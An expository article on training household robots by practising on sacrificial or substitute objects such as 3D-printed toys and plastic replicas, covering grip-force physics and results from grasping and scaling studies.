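# Household robots practising on expendable or substitute objects before handling valued ones

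## What a robot learns when it practises, and what a substitute object changes

Most household chores, such as loading a dishwasher, folding laundry or putting cups back on a shelf, consist mainly of manipulation, which means gripping, moving and releasing objects. Many research groups no longer program these movements by hand. Instead, the robot learns them from human demonstrations or from its own attempts, and its mistakes can damage whatever it is holding. One remedy is to let it practise on expendable objects, such as old clothes, cheap plates or plastic copies, before it handles valued ones. No published experiment seems to have followed a robot from practising on household replicas to handling an owner's valued originals, so the case for this approach rests on related experiments and some fairly simple physics of grip.

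### Demonstrations, and trial and error

The robot learns a policy, which is a program that repeatedly takes in readings from cameras and other sensors and outputs the robot's next small movement until the task ends. Imitation learning trains the policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the task by steering the robot or a hand-held device. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, a neural network receives an image from the recording, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to the movement the person made next.

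Dobb-E, the home robot system that Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues presented in *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), learns from demonstrations because its designers considered them safer than trial and error. A person spends about five minutes performing the new task some 24 times with "the Stick", a $25 reacher-grabber that carries an iPhone. The network outputs seven numbers: three for how far the gripper moves, three for how it turns and one for how wide it opens. Training takes about another 20 minutes, because the team had already trained the vision part on 13 hours of recordings from 22 New York homes. In 10 other homes, the robot succeeded in 81% of its attempts across 109 tasks. However, most of those tasks involved doors, drawers, chairs and towels, and the only plate was plastic.

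A demonstration can also leave out grip force, which matters most for a teacup. The Stick has no force sensor, so its recordings contain the grabber's path and opening but not how hard it squeezed. On the robot, the software rounds the gripper value to open or closed. Shafiullah and colleagues saw the robot press too hard at times and too lightly at others.

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trying actions and does not need to be shown the right movement. A person or a program scores each result with a number, the reward, and training shifts the policy towards the actions that brought more reward. If r_t is the reward at step t of an attempt, training searches for the policy π with the largest expected total, J(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]. Suppose the reward is 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The robot then gets the same reward for a cracked cup on the shelf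 as for a whole one, so some designers subtract points for stress on the object, as Ikemura, Dong and colleagues did in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Trial and error is useful even when five minutes of demonstration can teach a robot a task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π∗0.6* that a policy that only imitates accumulates small errors and can at best do as well as its demonstrations. Their robots, at the company Physical Intelligence, start from demonstrations and then practise the real task, with a score for each attempt and a person who sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. This roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, and the system folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

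A robot that learns by trial and error can break the objects it practises on. It finds out that a grip is too weak when the object falls, and that it is too strong when the object gives way. These failures do no damage in simulation, where large-scale trial and error has had its big successes, according to *OHP-RL* (2026). On a real robot, a bad early policy can end in a state from which no further learning is possible, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out, and a person has to step in when the robot or its surroundings break. A smashed cup is a clear example. Even when nothing breaks, every exploratory mistake uses up robot time, resets and attention to the hardware, according to *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026). The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) found successful learning on real robots much rarer than the use of policies already trained in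 simulation. Human overseers can prevent many accidents, but only those they see coming, and a person across the kitchen cannot see that a gripper is pressing with 10 newtons instead of 4.

### Sacrificial, substitute and valued objects

The valued object is the fragile, costly or irreplaceable thing that the owner eventually wants the robot to handle. A sacrificial object is a real object of the same kind that the owner is willing to lose. A substitute object is of a different make and stands in for the valued one.

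Whether a practice object is sacrificial or a substitute depends on the valued object. An old cotton shirt is a sacrificial object for a good shirt, because it hangs and creases in much the same way and little is lost if the robot tears it. For a silk blouse, the same shirt is closer to a substitute, because it has sleeves in the same places but little else in common with the blouse. Similarly, a plastic cup is a substitute for a porcelain one but a sacrificial object for a child's favourite plastic beaker.

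A 3D-printed copy of a teacup is also a substitute, but it can mislead, because it can have the teacup's exact shape while its weight, surface and strength are those of printed plastic. A simulated teacup is another substitute, and the programmer sets its weight and friction, so in principle it can be closer to the original than any plastic copy. In practice, the common simulators treat objects as rigid bodies, so the simulated teacup can't break, however roughly the robot handles it.

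Laboratories have worked with substitutes for years, mostly for convenience. Calli, Walsman and colleagues (2015), in *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research*, put together a standard set of everyday objects for robot tests. They wanted the objects to be durable, so the wine glass and the fruit are plastic. *Indirect Object-to-Robot Pose Estimation from an External Monocular RGB Camera* (2020) proposes 28 toy groceries that together cost less than 50 dollars. The toys had to be somewhat realistic, fit a typical gripper and be easy to buy anywhere. They didn't have to break like real groceries, because that didn't matter for the paper's purpose.

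For a robot that will go on to the real thing, the question is which properties of the practice object match:

- Shape and size settle where the fingers can go. They also affect damage, because the same cup may withstand a pinch at one spot and buckle at another.
- Appearance is what the cameras have to work with. One air fryer in the Dobb-E trials had a shiny handle that upset the depth sensor and reflected the demonstrator during recording and the robot afterwards. The robot opened it in none of ten attempts, against nine or ten out of ten for three other air fryers.
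- Weight and balance set the load on the fingers and the tendency to tip. A full cup is a different object from an empty one.
- Friction decides how much of that load a given squeeze can carry. Glaze, printed plastic and wet glass differ a good deal.
- Stiffness decides how far the object yields, and how much of the fingertip ends up touching it.
- The breaking threshold is the force or stress at which the object cracks, crushes, tears or collapses.

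How many of the substitute's properties must match the valued object's depends on whether success means completing the task or completing it without damage. A robot that has practised only on printed toys may pick up household objects, but this does not show that it can avoid damaging them. Shape and appearance matter most for completing the task, the breaking threshold matters only for avoiding damage, and weight, friction and stiffness affect both.

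Researchers often measure only whether a robot completes its task. *OopsieVerse* (2026) points out that most simulators do not register damage, so benchmarks built on them cannot distinguish careful handling from handling that would have wrecked the object. For *ManiPhysicsBench*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) measured this difference by running ten publicly available vision-language-action models (large policies pretrained on images, text and robot data, which take instructions in words) on a simulated arm. They recorded the contact forces and computed for each grasp whether the real object would have survived. Over the six more easily damaged objects, the models completed 48.3% of their attempts, and 13.5% without damage. With the egg, the figures were 45.0% and 0.8%. The team calculated damage in software from material data and has not yet checked the results on real robots, but an error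 in the damage thresholds would have to be very large to explain such a gap.

### The grip window

The physics of holding a cup shows why a substitute can teach the wrong squeeze. Two fingers press on the cup from opposite sides, each with force F. Friction lets each finger hold up at most μF, where μ is the friction coefficient between finger and cup, so the pair can hold up 2μF. The cup stays put if this is at least its weight, mass m times gravity g:

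2μF ≥ mg, and therefore F ≥ mg / (2μ).

Each finger must also press with less than the force F_break at which the cup gives way. The range between the two limits is the grip window:

mg / (2μ) ≤ F < F_break.

(Some authors write the lower limit without the 2, because they count the force of both fingers together.)

In an illustrative case, a plastic replica has a mass of 60 g and a friction coefficient of 0.5, and a porcelain cup of the same shape has a mass of 250 g and a coefficient of 0.3. The replica weighs about 0.59 N, so each of two fingers must press with 0.59 / (2 × 0.5), or about 0.6 N, to hold it. The porcelain cup weighs about 2.45 N, so each finger must press with 2.45 / (2 × 0.3), or about 4.1 N, which is about seven times as much. A robot that has learned on the replica that 2 N is enough is using more than three times the force the replica needs. On the porcelain cup, the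 same 2 N supports only 1.2 N, about half the weight, and the cup drops.

This also affects human demonstrators. People grip somewhat harder than the minimum, and *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* reports that on a given surface they keep grip force nearly proportional to load for objects from about 30 g up to 1 kg. Someone who demonstrates with a 60 g replica will therefore use a grip force suited to 60 g, and any force the recording captures will be wrong for a valued object of a different weight.

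Squeezing every object harder to avoid dropping it can damage some of them. Park and colleagues computed the minimum force needed to hold the objects in their benchmark and the force that damages them, both in newtons per finger. The damage figure is a median because it changes with where the gripper takes hold.

| Object | Least force to lift | Median force at damage |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic portion cup | 0.012 | 1.60 |
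| Egg | 0.425 | 5.05 |
| Strawberry | 0.152 | 6.40 |
| Boiled potato | 0.627 | 8.15 |
| Cherry tomato | 0.568 | 11.01 |
| Walnut | 0.098 | 63.50 |

A robot that had learned to grip with 2 N could handle everything here except the portion cup, which it would typically dent. A robot that had practised on walnuts could have settled on 20 N without any failures, and it would then crush the next egg it gripped.

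Few policies output a force directly. In this benchmark, as on many robots, the policy sets a target opening and the gripper moves towards it. When an object is in the way, each finger presses with about one newton for every millimetre its target lies inside the object. The models mostly commanded the gripper to open or close fully, in similar proportions for the egg and the walnut, which is consistent with training data that label the gripper only as open or closed. Park and colleagues retrained one model with closing targets suited to each object. Undamaged completions rose from 13.9% to 25.0%, while completions overall fell from 70.8% to 38.9%. Other details of the training also changed, so the new labels may not fully explain either result. The retrained model still damaged the paper cup and the portion cup every time it completed the task, and its training labels described them only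 as "cup". A robot that moves from a plastic teacup to a porcelain one faces the same problem.

The formula is a simplification, and in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, Beveridge and Nayar (2026) add a second term for soft materials: μF + τA ≥ mg, where F is now the total grip force, A is the contact area and τ is the strength with which the touching surfaces resist sliding. A soft object spreads against the fingertip, which increases A, so the robot can hold it with less force than friction alone would suggest. A robot practising on a rubbery replica can therefore learn the wrong grip force even if the replica's weight and friction coefficient are right.

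A robot with a sense of touch might not need to reuse the grip force it learned in practice. The controller in *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects* (2026) works out the necessary grip during the grasp from the forces at the fingers, without knowing the object's properties beforehand. Beveridge and Nayar's method starts from what is typical for the class of object and corrects it by touch within a fraction of a second. In 5,000 simulated grasps of fruit and vegetables, a constant 3 N grip lifted every object but exceeded the necessary force by 2.07 N on average. Their method exceeded it by 0.21 N and lifted 95% of the objects, or 93% when they deliberately gave it the wrong class. This is encouraging for practice on substitutes, because a robot that expects plastic and meets porcelain has also started from the wrong class, though nobody has tried this with crockery.

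Touch helps mainly with the lower limit on grip force. The robot can feel a cup begin to slip and tighten its grip in time, but it may get no usable signal before porcelain cracks. *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips* (2025) recommends gripping objects of unknown fragility with a certain margin above the minimum force. This is sensible, but it relies on a guess that the extra force won't break the object. The direct way to find the upper limit is to break some cups, and the result applies to the good cup only if the broken ones were about as strong.

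## Grasping household objects after practice on printed toys

A robot can learn to grasp household objects by practising on objects that look very little like them. In *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys*, Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm only on 3D-printed assemblies of simple shapes, then had it pick up 64 household objects that it had never handled. It lifted them in about two thirds of its attempts. Roboticists call this use of a policy on new objects, without further training on them, zero-shot transfer. None of the toys copied a household object, so the experiment tests how well a robot can grasp real objects when its practice objects share only simple parts with them.

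### Making the toys and recording the grasps

A program assembles each toy from one to five pieces, each a sphere, cuboid, cylinder or ring. It gives every piece a random angle and a random size within limits (a sphere can be 1 to 8 cm across, a ring 6 to 20 cm). The centre of each new piece lies inside an earlier one, so the toy holds together. The whole toy gets one of four colours. Of the 250 toys in the main set, 103 are single pieces and 147 combine two to five.

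Printing the toys in PLA, a stiff plastic, took eight printers four weeks. The walls of the first rings were so thin that the rings snapped when removed from the printer, so the team made the walls thicker.

A person recorded demonstrations by steering the arm with a virtual-reality hand controller and picking up each toy in one smooth movement. Foam on the table protected the objects. The team kept 1,500 successful grasps, an average of six per toy, and deliberately varied how they gripped each toy. They also built a simulated version of the experiment, with 2,500 demonstrations.

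The policy learns from these recordings by behaviour cloning. On the real arm it receives images from two cameras beside the table, together with the arm's seven joint angles and the state of the gripper, for the last 16 time steps. It outputs the same eight numbers for the next 16 steps. Training reduces the average difference between the predicted numbers â and the recorded numbers a:

L = (1 / (16 × 8)) × Σ |â − a|,

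where the sum runs over the 16 steps and the eight numbers. None of these numbers is a force, so grip force is missing from these recordings, as it was from Dobb-E's.

### Detection pooling

A policy trained on plain red and blue blocks could easily fail on a mustard bottle with a printed label. Niu and colleagues attribute their robot's success mainly to an image-processing method they call detection pooling.

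The policy's vision network cuts each image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, or features, for every patch. Through a mechanism called attention, the features of each patch take in information from all the others. The network then usually condenses everything into one list for the whole image, which mixes the object with the table and whatever stands behind it. Detection pooling keeps the object separate in three steps:

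1. A detector draws a box around the object, and SAM 2, a general-purpose program for outlining things in images and video, traces the object inside the box. This gives a mask, which marks the patches that belong to the object. The team trained the detector on 200 pictures of toys that they had labelled by hand.
2. The network blocks attention between patches on the object and patches off it. The object's patches still exchange information with one another.
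3. The network averages the features of the object's patches and discards the rest.

If O is the set of patches on the object and h_i are the final features of patch i, the policy receives

v = (1/|O|) × Σ h_i, summed over all i in O.

Without the blocking in step 2, the object's patches would absorb information about the background before the averaging. The policy still receives the object's location, because the network adds each patch's position in the image to its features.

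In simulation, the team compared detection pooling with three standard ways of condensing the image, keeping the rest of the policy the same. After 2,500 demonstrations, the policy with detection pooling succeeded in 80% of its attempts on 65 household objects. The others ranged from 40.58% (a plain average over all patches) to 51.63% (an average with learned weights). With 250 demonstrations, detection pooling reached 56.63%, more than any of the alternatives achieved with 2,500.

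The simulator supplied perfect masks, which a robot won't have in a real kitchen. However, success fell only to 77.98% when the team shifted the boxes so that they overlapped the correct ones by 60%. Clutter reduced success more, to 67.21% with two to five other objects on the table, which is fewer than most kitchen shelves hold.

### The test on real household objects

The 64 objects came from the YCB set, named after Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, the universities whose researchers compiled it. Calli and colleagues wanted laboratories to be able to test their robots on the same physical objects, so they chose ordinary consumer products that cost about $350 in total and fit in a large suitcase. These include packaged food, kitchenware, tools, balls and toy bricks. The set has become a common benchmark for grasping, and *Integrating High-Resolution Tactile Sensing into Grasp Stability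 Prediction* (2022) reports that the set has 77 items.

The YCB set is less useful for studying breakage because its makers left out fragile objects, and even the plate, bowl and mug are enamelled metal. A robot that practises on printed toys and then passes a test on this set has therefore transferred its grasping skill only between sturdy objects.

Niu and colleagues divided the work area into 16 cells and tried each object once in every cell, in a random orientation, for a total of 1,024 attempts per policy. An attempt counted as a success if the robot lifted the object securely to more than 20 cm. They compared their policy, LEGO ("LEarning to Grasp from tOys"), with two much larger vision-language-action models, π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT.

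| Policy | Trained on the toys? | Success on 64 real objects |
|---|---|---|
| LEGO | Yes, and on no other robot data | 66.67% |
| π0-FAST, as pretrained | No | 61.82% |
| π0-FAST | Yes, after pretraining | 76.56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes, after pretraining | 9.47% |

LEGO's result is impressive because it had trained only on printed toys, whereas π0-FAST's pretraining included a large collection of recordings from the same type of arm. But the best policy in the table is π0-FAST trained on the toys, and it beat LEGO by almost ten percentage points. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Niu and colleagues write that their model outperforms state-of-the-art approaches that rely on far more data. This is true of OpenVLA-OFT and of π0-FAST as pretrained, but not of π0-FAST trained on the toys.

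For a household, π0-FAST's improvement from 61.82% to 76.56% may be the most interesting result, because the robot someone buys will probably come with a large pretrained policy. The toys may not account for the whole gain of about 15 points. The authors acknowledge that the extra training also adapted the model to their laboratory's table, cameras and robot. They also switched the model from controlling joint speeds to controlling joint positions. To separate the effect of the toys from these other changes, one could train π0-FAST on the same number of demonstrations in the same room with a few ordinary objects, and see how much of the gain remains.

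OpenVLA-OFT's very low score probably isn't a fair measure of how well practice on toys works either, because the team had it predict changes in joint angles, while LEGO predicted the angles themselves. In simulation, LEGO's success rate fell from 80% to 37.02% when the team trained it to predict changes instead.

The team also trained LEGO on a humanoid robot with human-like hands, using 500 demonstrations. The robot picked up 13 everyday objects in 50.77% of attempts, at five attempts per object. Unresponsive thumb joints limited testing, so this is only weak evidence that the approach works beyond simple grippers.

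### How much the shape of the toys mattered

Niu and colleagues studied the choice of toys in simulation, and simulated results don't always carry over to real robots. After training on the toys, π0-FAST scored best on the real arm but worst in the main simulated comparison, where it never exceeded 9%. The authors put this down to the small amount of data and to the difference between the simulator and the real robots used in its pretraining. The comparisons between sets of toys are probably more reliable than those between models, because they all use the LEGO model, which did reasonably well in both settings.

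The number of demonstrations had a larger effect than the number of toys. The team made sets of between 1 and 1,000 toys and trained policies on up to 2,500 demonstrations from each set. Adding toys helped less as the sets grew, and with enough demonstrations 15 toys were nearly sufficient. A laboratory repeating the experiment could therefore print far fewer toys and spend the time saved recording grasps, though a robot practising on ordinary household objects may need a different number.

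With 2,500 demonstrations, a policy trained on toys of all four colours succeeded in 80% of its attempts, slightly more than the 76.35% for a policy trained only on red toys.

Leaving out spheres lowered the success rate the most. With 1,000 demonstrations, the policy reached 63.08% without spheres and about 72% when cuboids, cylinders or rings were left out instead. The policy trained on all four shapes reached 71.15%, so with that many demonstrations, any one of the other three shapes seems to have been dispensable. Spheres may have mattered more because the YCB set contains many round objects, including a plastic apple, orange, peach and plum and several balls.

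The number of pieces in each toy mattered. Policies trained on 250 demonstrations with only two-piece toys succeeded 44.42% of the time, while those trained only on five-piece toys succeeded 10.19% of the time. Niu and colleagues suggest this is because most test objects have two or three distinct parts. Some resemblance between practice and test objects therefore seems to help.

To measure resemblance directly, the team calculated how far each test object was from the most similar toy, using the Chamfer distance. In its usual form, one covers the surfaces of both objects with points, finds the nearest point on the other object for each of them, and averages the distances. Two identical shapes, suitably lined up, have a distance close to zero. The team then sorted the 65 objects into three groups:

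| Distance from the closest toy | Objects | Mean distance | Success, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 22 | 0.057 | 75.6% ± 13.8 |
| Middling | 21 | 0.099 | 83.0% ± 12.0 |
| Far | 22 | 0.130 | 81.5% ± 12.7 |

The robot did no worse on the objects least like any toy. Niu and colleagues conclude that its grasping doesn't depend strongly on geometric similarity. This is reasonable, but each group has only about 22 objects, so the intervals are wide enough that the robot could still be ten points worse at grasping the least toy-like objects.

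The Chamfer distance also compares entire surfaces, while a two-fingered gripper needs only two suitable places on opposite sides. A frying pan may differ greatly from every toy in overall shape, even though its handle is much like a printed cylinder. This would explain why the overall distance made no visible difference while the number of pieces did. The toys would have needed the right kinds of places to grip, and a toy made of five overlapping pieces may have few that resemble those on a bottle or a box. Nobody has measured how similar the gripped parts alone are, so this remains a guess.

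The test also counted any grasp that lifted the object as a success. Picking up a teacup by the rim would pass, but it's a poor start for hanging the cup on a hook by its handle. For tasks like that, a robot may learn things from a replica with the handle in the right place that it can't learn from random toys.

### Random shapes before and after the toys

The idea of practising on unrealistic shapes is older than the printed toys. Tobin, Biewald and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, trained a grasping system on a million simulated scenes, each with one randomly assembled object. Domain randomization means varying properties such as colour or friction during training so that the system doesn't depend on one value. Tobin and colleagues applied it to shape. They cut more than 40,000 computer models of objects into over 400,000 pieces and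 joined up to 15 of them to make each new object. Like the printed toys, these objects were strange shapes made of familiar parts.

A program tried 2,000 grasps on each object in the simulator. One neural network learned from the results to propose 20 promising grasps for a new object, and a second learned to choose among them using a close-up from a camera on the gripper. The paper's 92% success rate on YCB objects comes from simulation. On the real robot, the team used a simpler version with only the first network and one overhead depth image (an image that records distances).

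| Test by Tobin and colleagues | Simulated or real | Success |
|---|---|---|
| New random objects, both networks | Simulated | 84% |
| YCB objects, both networks | Simulated | 92% |
| YCB objects, first network only | Simulated | 89% |
| 30 YCB objects, first network only | Real | 80% (24 of 30) |

Thirty attempts are not many, and a true success rate anywhere between about 63% and 90% would fit the real result.

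Tobin and colleagues also trained the system on a million scenes with realistic objects, and it then reached 93% on the simulated YCB objects, about the same as after training on random ones. With fewer training objects, however, training on realistic shapes worked significantly better. This matters for household robots, which will practise on dozens of objects rather than a million. It also raises the question of whether LEGO would have learned more from 15 real kitchen objects than from 15 toys.

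Two of the real robot's failures had little to do with shape. The depth camera couldn't sense a clear plastic lid properly, and the robot failed to lift a hammer. The authors think the hammer was a problem because every training object had uniform density, so the system had never practised with anything that had most of its weight at one end. A lidded casserole or a half-full jug could cause similar trouble.

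In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues built uneven weight into their practice objects. Their simulated tools have a handle and a head, each a cylinder or a cuboid, which can differ in density. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy for a robot arm with a many-fingered hand to pick up these tools and turn them to random positions. Without further training, the policy then handled 12 real tools, including hammers, brushes and spatulas, in 120 runs, and did about as well as policies trained for one particular tool and task.

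The policy receives the tool's position and a rough box around the part to grip, but not the tool's weight. Kedia and colleagues gave it a memory of what has happened so far so that it could work out hidden properties such as weight while handling the tool. If this works as intended, a robot could adjust to a valued object that is heavier than its practice objects.

But their training encouraged a firm grip. The reward had terms for moving smoothly, grasping the tool and bringing it closer to the target position, but none for pressing gently. The simulator also pushed and twisted the tool at random so that the policy would learn to hold on tightly. A tight grip is sensible for hammering a nail, but it could break a wine glass.

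### Weight, grip force and damage

The printed toys were probably much lighter than many objects in the YCB set. Niu and colleagues list printer settings that give each toy a thin shell and an inside that is only 10% plastic. By a rough calculation, a printed cube 6 cm wide would weigh about 55 g. The YCB mug weighs 118 g, the tomato soup can 349 g and the mustard bottle 431 g. With the same friction, the soup can needs about six times as much grip force as the cube.

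Even so, LEGO lifted about two thirds of the objects it tried to lift. The most likely explanation is that it gripped firmly enough for the heavier objects without visibly damaging the toys or the tins. Both tolerate a wide range of grip force, and nothing in LEGO's training would have taught it to use less force on an egg.

The scoring could not have revealed this kind of problem, because a crushed carton lifted 20 cm above the table counts as a success. The same is true of a second task the team tried in simulation, in which LEGO pushed objects to a target area and succeeded 81.83% of the time. The authors describe this task as requiring precise force control, but the score depends only on whether the object arrived.

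Niu and colleagues warn that performance may get worse on objects with different physical properties, and they note that they studied only single grasps, not longer tasks such as folding cloth. The first limitation matters more to an owner with good china. Printed toys could be a cheap way to teach a robot where to put its fingers, but the robot would have to learn how hard to grip from something else.

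The team could have learned more with little extra work by checking the objects for damage after each lift. Even the sturdy YCB set includes some that a gripper can dent, such as the cardboard gelatin box.

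## How many practice objects a robot needs, and how they should differ

In the simulated experiments with printed toys, 15 toys were nearly enough for learning to pick things up. The best evidence for ordinary household objects comes from *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), which measured how well a real robot handles a new object after practising on between one and 32 others of the same kind. Roboticists call this object-level generalization. Eight practice objects were enough for a fairly good result and 32 for a very good one, as long as the robot stayed where the researchers had recorded its demonstrations.

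### From one bottle to 32

The team studied two tasks in detail. In one, the robot grips a drinks bottle, tips it over a mug and sets it down on a red coaster. (The cap stays on, so no water flows.) In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and puts it on a mouse pad, facing forward. If the mouse lies at an angle, the robot has to push it straight first. The team counts each set of items used in a task as one object, so 32 objects in the pouring task means 32 bottles and 32 mugs.

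People recorded 120 demonstrations per object with a hand-held gripper, all in the same place. The team then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 randomly chosen objects. For each number of objects, it trained separate policies on all the demonstrations, half of them, a quarter and so on, skipping combinations with too few demonstrations, which gave 21 policies per task. Each policy attempted the task five times with each of eight new objects. A tester who didn't know which policy was running gave each step of the task 0 to 3 points, and the score is the share of possible points earned.

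| Objects in training | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The team describes this pattern as a power law. If N is the number of objects and Y is the shortfall from a perfect score (1 minus the score), then

Y = β × N^α.

Here β is the shortfall after practice on one object, and the exponent α, which is negative, sets how fast the shortfall shrinks. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, log Y = α log N + log β, so one can find both numbers by fitting a line to the scores. For the scores in the table, this gives almost the same result in both tasks:

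1 − score ≈ 0.83 × N^(−0.70).

Each doubling of the number of objects therefore cuts the shortfall by about 38%, since 2^(−0.70) is about 0.62. Halving the shortfall takes about 2.7 times as many objects. The first few bottles reduce the shortfall far more than the last few.

The formula is based on only six points per task, and it assumes that the score keeps rising towards 1. The team acknowledges that some errors may remain no matter how many objects are added, but six points are too few to estimate how many. It used a similar fit to predict that the mouse task would need 1,191 combinations of object and place to score 0.99 with new objects in new places, but left others to check this. The larger training sets also contain the smaller ones, so the score for one object depends on a single bottle and mug, and a different pair might have done better or worse.

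With more objects, the robot needed fewer demonstrations of each. The next table compares policies that all trained on roughly 480 demonstrations.

| Objects × demonstrations of each | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 120 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 8 × 60 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 16 × 30 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 32 × 15 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the pouring task, 15 demonstrations with each of 32 bottles were almost as good as 120 with each. An owner with limited time would therefore do well to change the bottle often. Extra demonstrations helped more in the mouse task, where the robot scored 0.70 after 15 demonstrations per object and 0.93 after 120. This may be because a mouse is flat and leaves little room for error in placing the fingers.

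A few dozen bottles were also enough to adapt the robot's vision network to the task only because the network had already learned from a large collection of images. When the team started the pouring policy with an untrained network instead, its score dropped from 0.90 to 0.03.

A score above 0.9 is also weak evidence that the robot would avoid breaking things. If the robot released the mouse too high above the pad, and the mouse bounced and shifted a little, the attempt still earned two of the three points for that step and could count as a success. A saucer dropped the same way might break. The robot lost points for knocking over the mug but not for squeezing too hard.

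### Practising in one corner of one home

In a separate experiment, the team recorded demonstrations with the same object in up to 32 environments, which differed in lighting, background and surrounding clutter. It then tested the policies with that object in eight new environments. Practising in 32 environments instead of one raised the robot's score from 0.14 to 0.96 for pouring and from 0.22 to 0.87 for placing the mouse. The same kind of fit gives exponents of about −0.84 for pouring and −0.47 for the mouse.

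The team concludes that new places are harder than new objects for these tasks. This seems right when there are only a few of either. With eight, for example, the pouring score was 0.69 for places and 0.81 for objects. The comparison is loose because the two experiments took place in separate rounds of testing, and the team warns against comparing scores across rounds.

This is less of a problem for a robot that practises with a few items in one corner of one home if it doesn't need to work anywhere else. The experiment with different bottles also took place in one environment, and the robot scored 0.94 with bottles it had never handled. A robot that practises and works at the same kitchen counter is in a similar position. Practice at the counter may not be enough if the good cups are kept in a dining-room cabinet. The owner should then put the cheap cups in that cabinet for practice, in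 both daylight and lamplight.

Even at one counter, a mobile robot rarely stops in exactly the same spot twice. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which tested vision-language-action models in simulation, performance fell most when the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting posture changed. The Tsinghua team advises people recording demonstrations to start each one with the gripper at a different height and angle, because a policy that always starts from the same pose becomes too dependent on it.

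Practice objects should also appear in different places. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested policies on pairings of object and location that were absent from training. In the harder tests, the policies remained much better at picking up an object than at picking up the one named in the instruction. Suppose the old mugs are always by the sink during practice and the porcelain cup never is. If someone later leaves the porcelain cup there and asks for an old mug, the robot may take the porcelain cup.

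The team recommends recording in as many places as possible, with one new object in each and about 50 demonstrations per object. Four people following this advice collected enough data in an afternoon for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The robot succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of its attempts, respectively, in eight new places. The recommendation suits a company that sells robots to thousands of homes, but a household has only a few rooms. Adding more objects in each environment raised the score when the team used few environments, but made almost no difference when it used 16.

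The averages can also hide a bad result for one home. When both the place and the objects were new, the pouring robot succeeded in 85% of its attempts overall, but in only 40% at one of the eight locations. The robot made only five attempts at each location, so chance may explain some of the difference.

### Changing one property at a time

The bottles and mugs differed in colour, size and shape at once. The team chose this because objects in real homes also differ in many ways at once, but it is therefore impossible to tell from the results which differences mattered. Other researchers have trained a policy on one version of an object and then changed a single property for the test.

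In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained policies on 20 simulated tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task in unchanged scenes. They then tested each policy with one of 14 factors changed, such as the colour of the object, the lighting or the friction. They also rebuilt four of the tasks with a real arm and 3D-printed objects, and reprinted the objects in other colours, textures and sizes. The results below are for PerAct, a policy that works from a three-dimensional picture of the scene and had not been trained on real-world images beforehand.

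Two studies tested more recent models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made containers 8 to 25 times heavier, as if they were full. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven vision-language-action models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including a change in how objects move.

| Property changed | Simulated or real | Policy and number of tasks | Effect on success |
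|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Real | PerAct, 4 | 82.6% lower |
| Colour | Simulated | PerAct, 20 | From 34.5% to 24.0% |
| Texture | Simulated | PerAct, 10 | From 38.0% to 28.8% |
| Size | Real | PerAct, 4 | 4.3% higher |
| Size | Simulated | PerAct, 17 | From 39.1% to 33.6% |
| Weight | Simulated | PerAct, 2 | From 56% to 44% |
| Friction | Simulated | PerAct, 2 | From 56% to 38% |
| Weight, with contents visible | Simulated | π0-FAST, 10 | From 93% to 74% |
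| Weight, with contents visible | Simulated | π0.5, 10 | From 90% to 77% |
| How the object moves | Simulated | Seven models, 40 | About 30% lower |

The simulated PerAct figures are averages of the results that Pumacay and colleagues list for each task. The starting values differ because the simulator could change some properties in only some of the tasks.

**Colour and texture.** The largest loss in the table came from printing an otherwise identical object in another colour. Pumacay and colleagues saw that the robot often misjudged where and at what angle to grip it. This mistake wastes an attempt with a plastic block but could knock over a vase. The real-world policy had trained on five demonstrations per task, so its result is closer to a worst case than to what an owner should expect.

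Newer policies trained on large collections of images cope better with changes in appearance. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, with ACT, a smaller policy trained from scratch. Changes to colours, textures, lighting, background and camera position lowered ACT's success by about 29% on average and π0.5's by 8 to 10%. These figures appear to be percentage points, and π0.5 started with a lower success rate (21% of attempts with one arm, against 29% for ACT), so its rate could not fall as far.

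Changes in colour can still hurt a pretrained model's performance, however. In *RobustVLA* (2025), a pretrained model succeeded in 54% to 70% of simulated trials, depending on the training method, when the colours of the whole camera image shifted. Under changed lighting, it succeeded in 89% to 96%. A shift in the whole image is a harsher test than a cup of a different colour, and practising only on red toys did little harm to the performance of Niu and colleagues' policy. Still, cheap cups come in every colour, so there is little reason to practise on only one colour.

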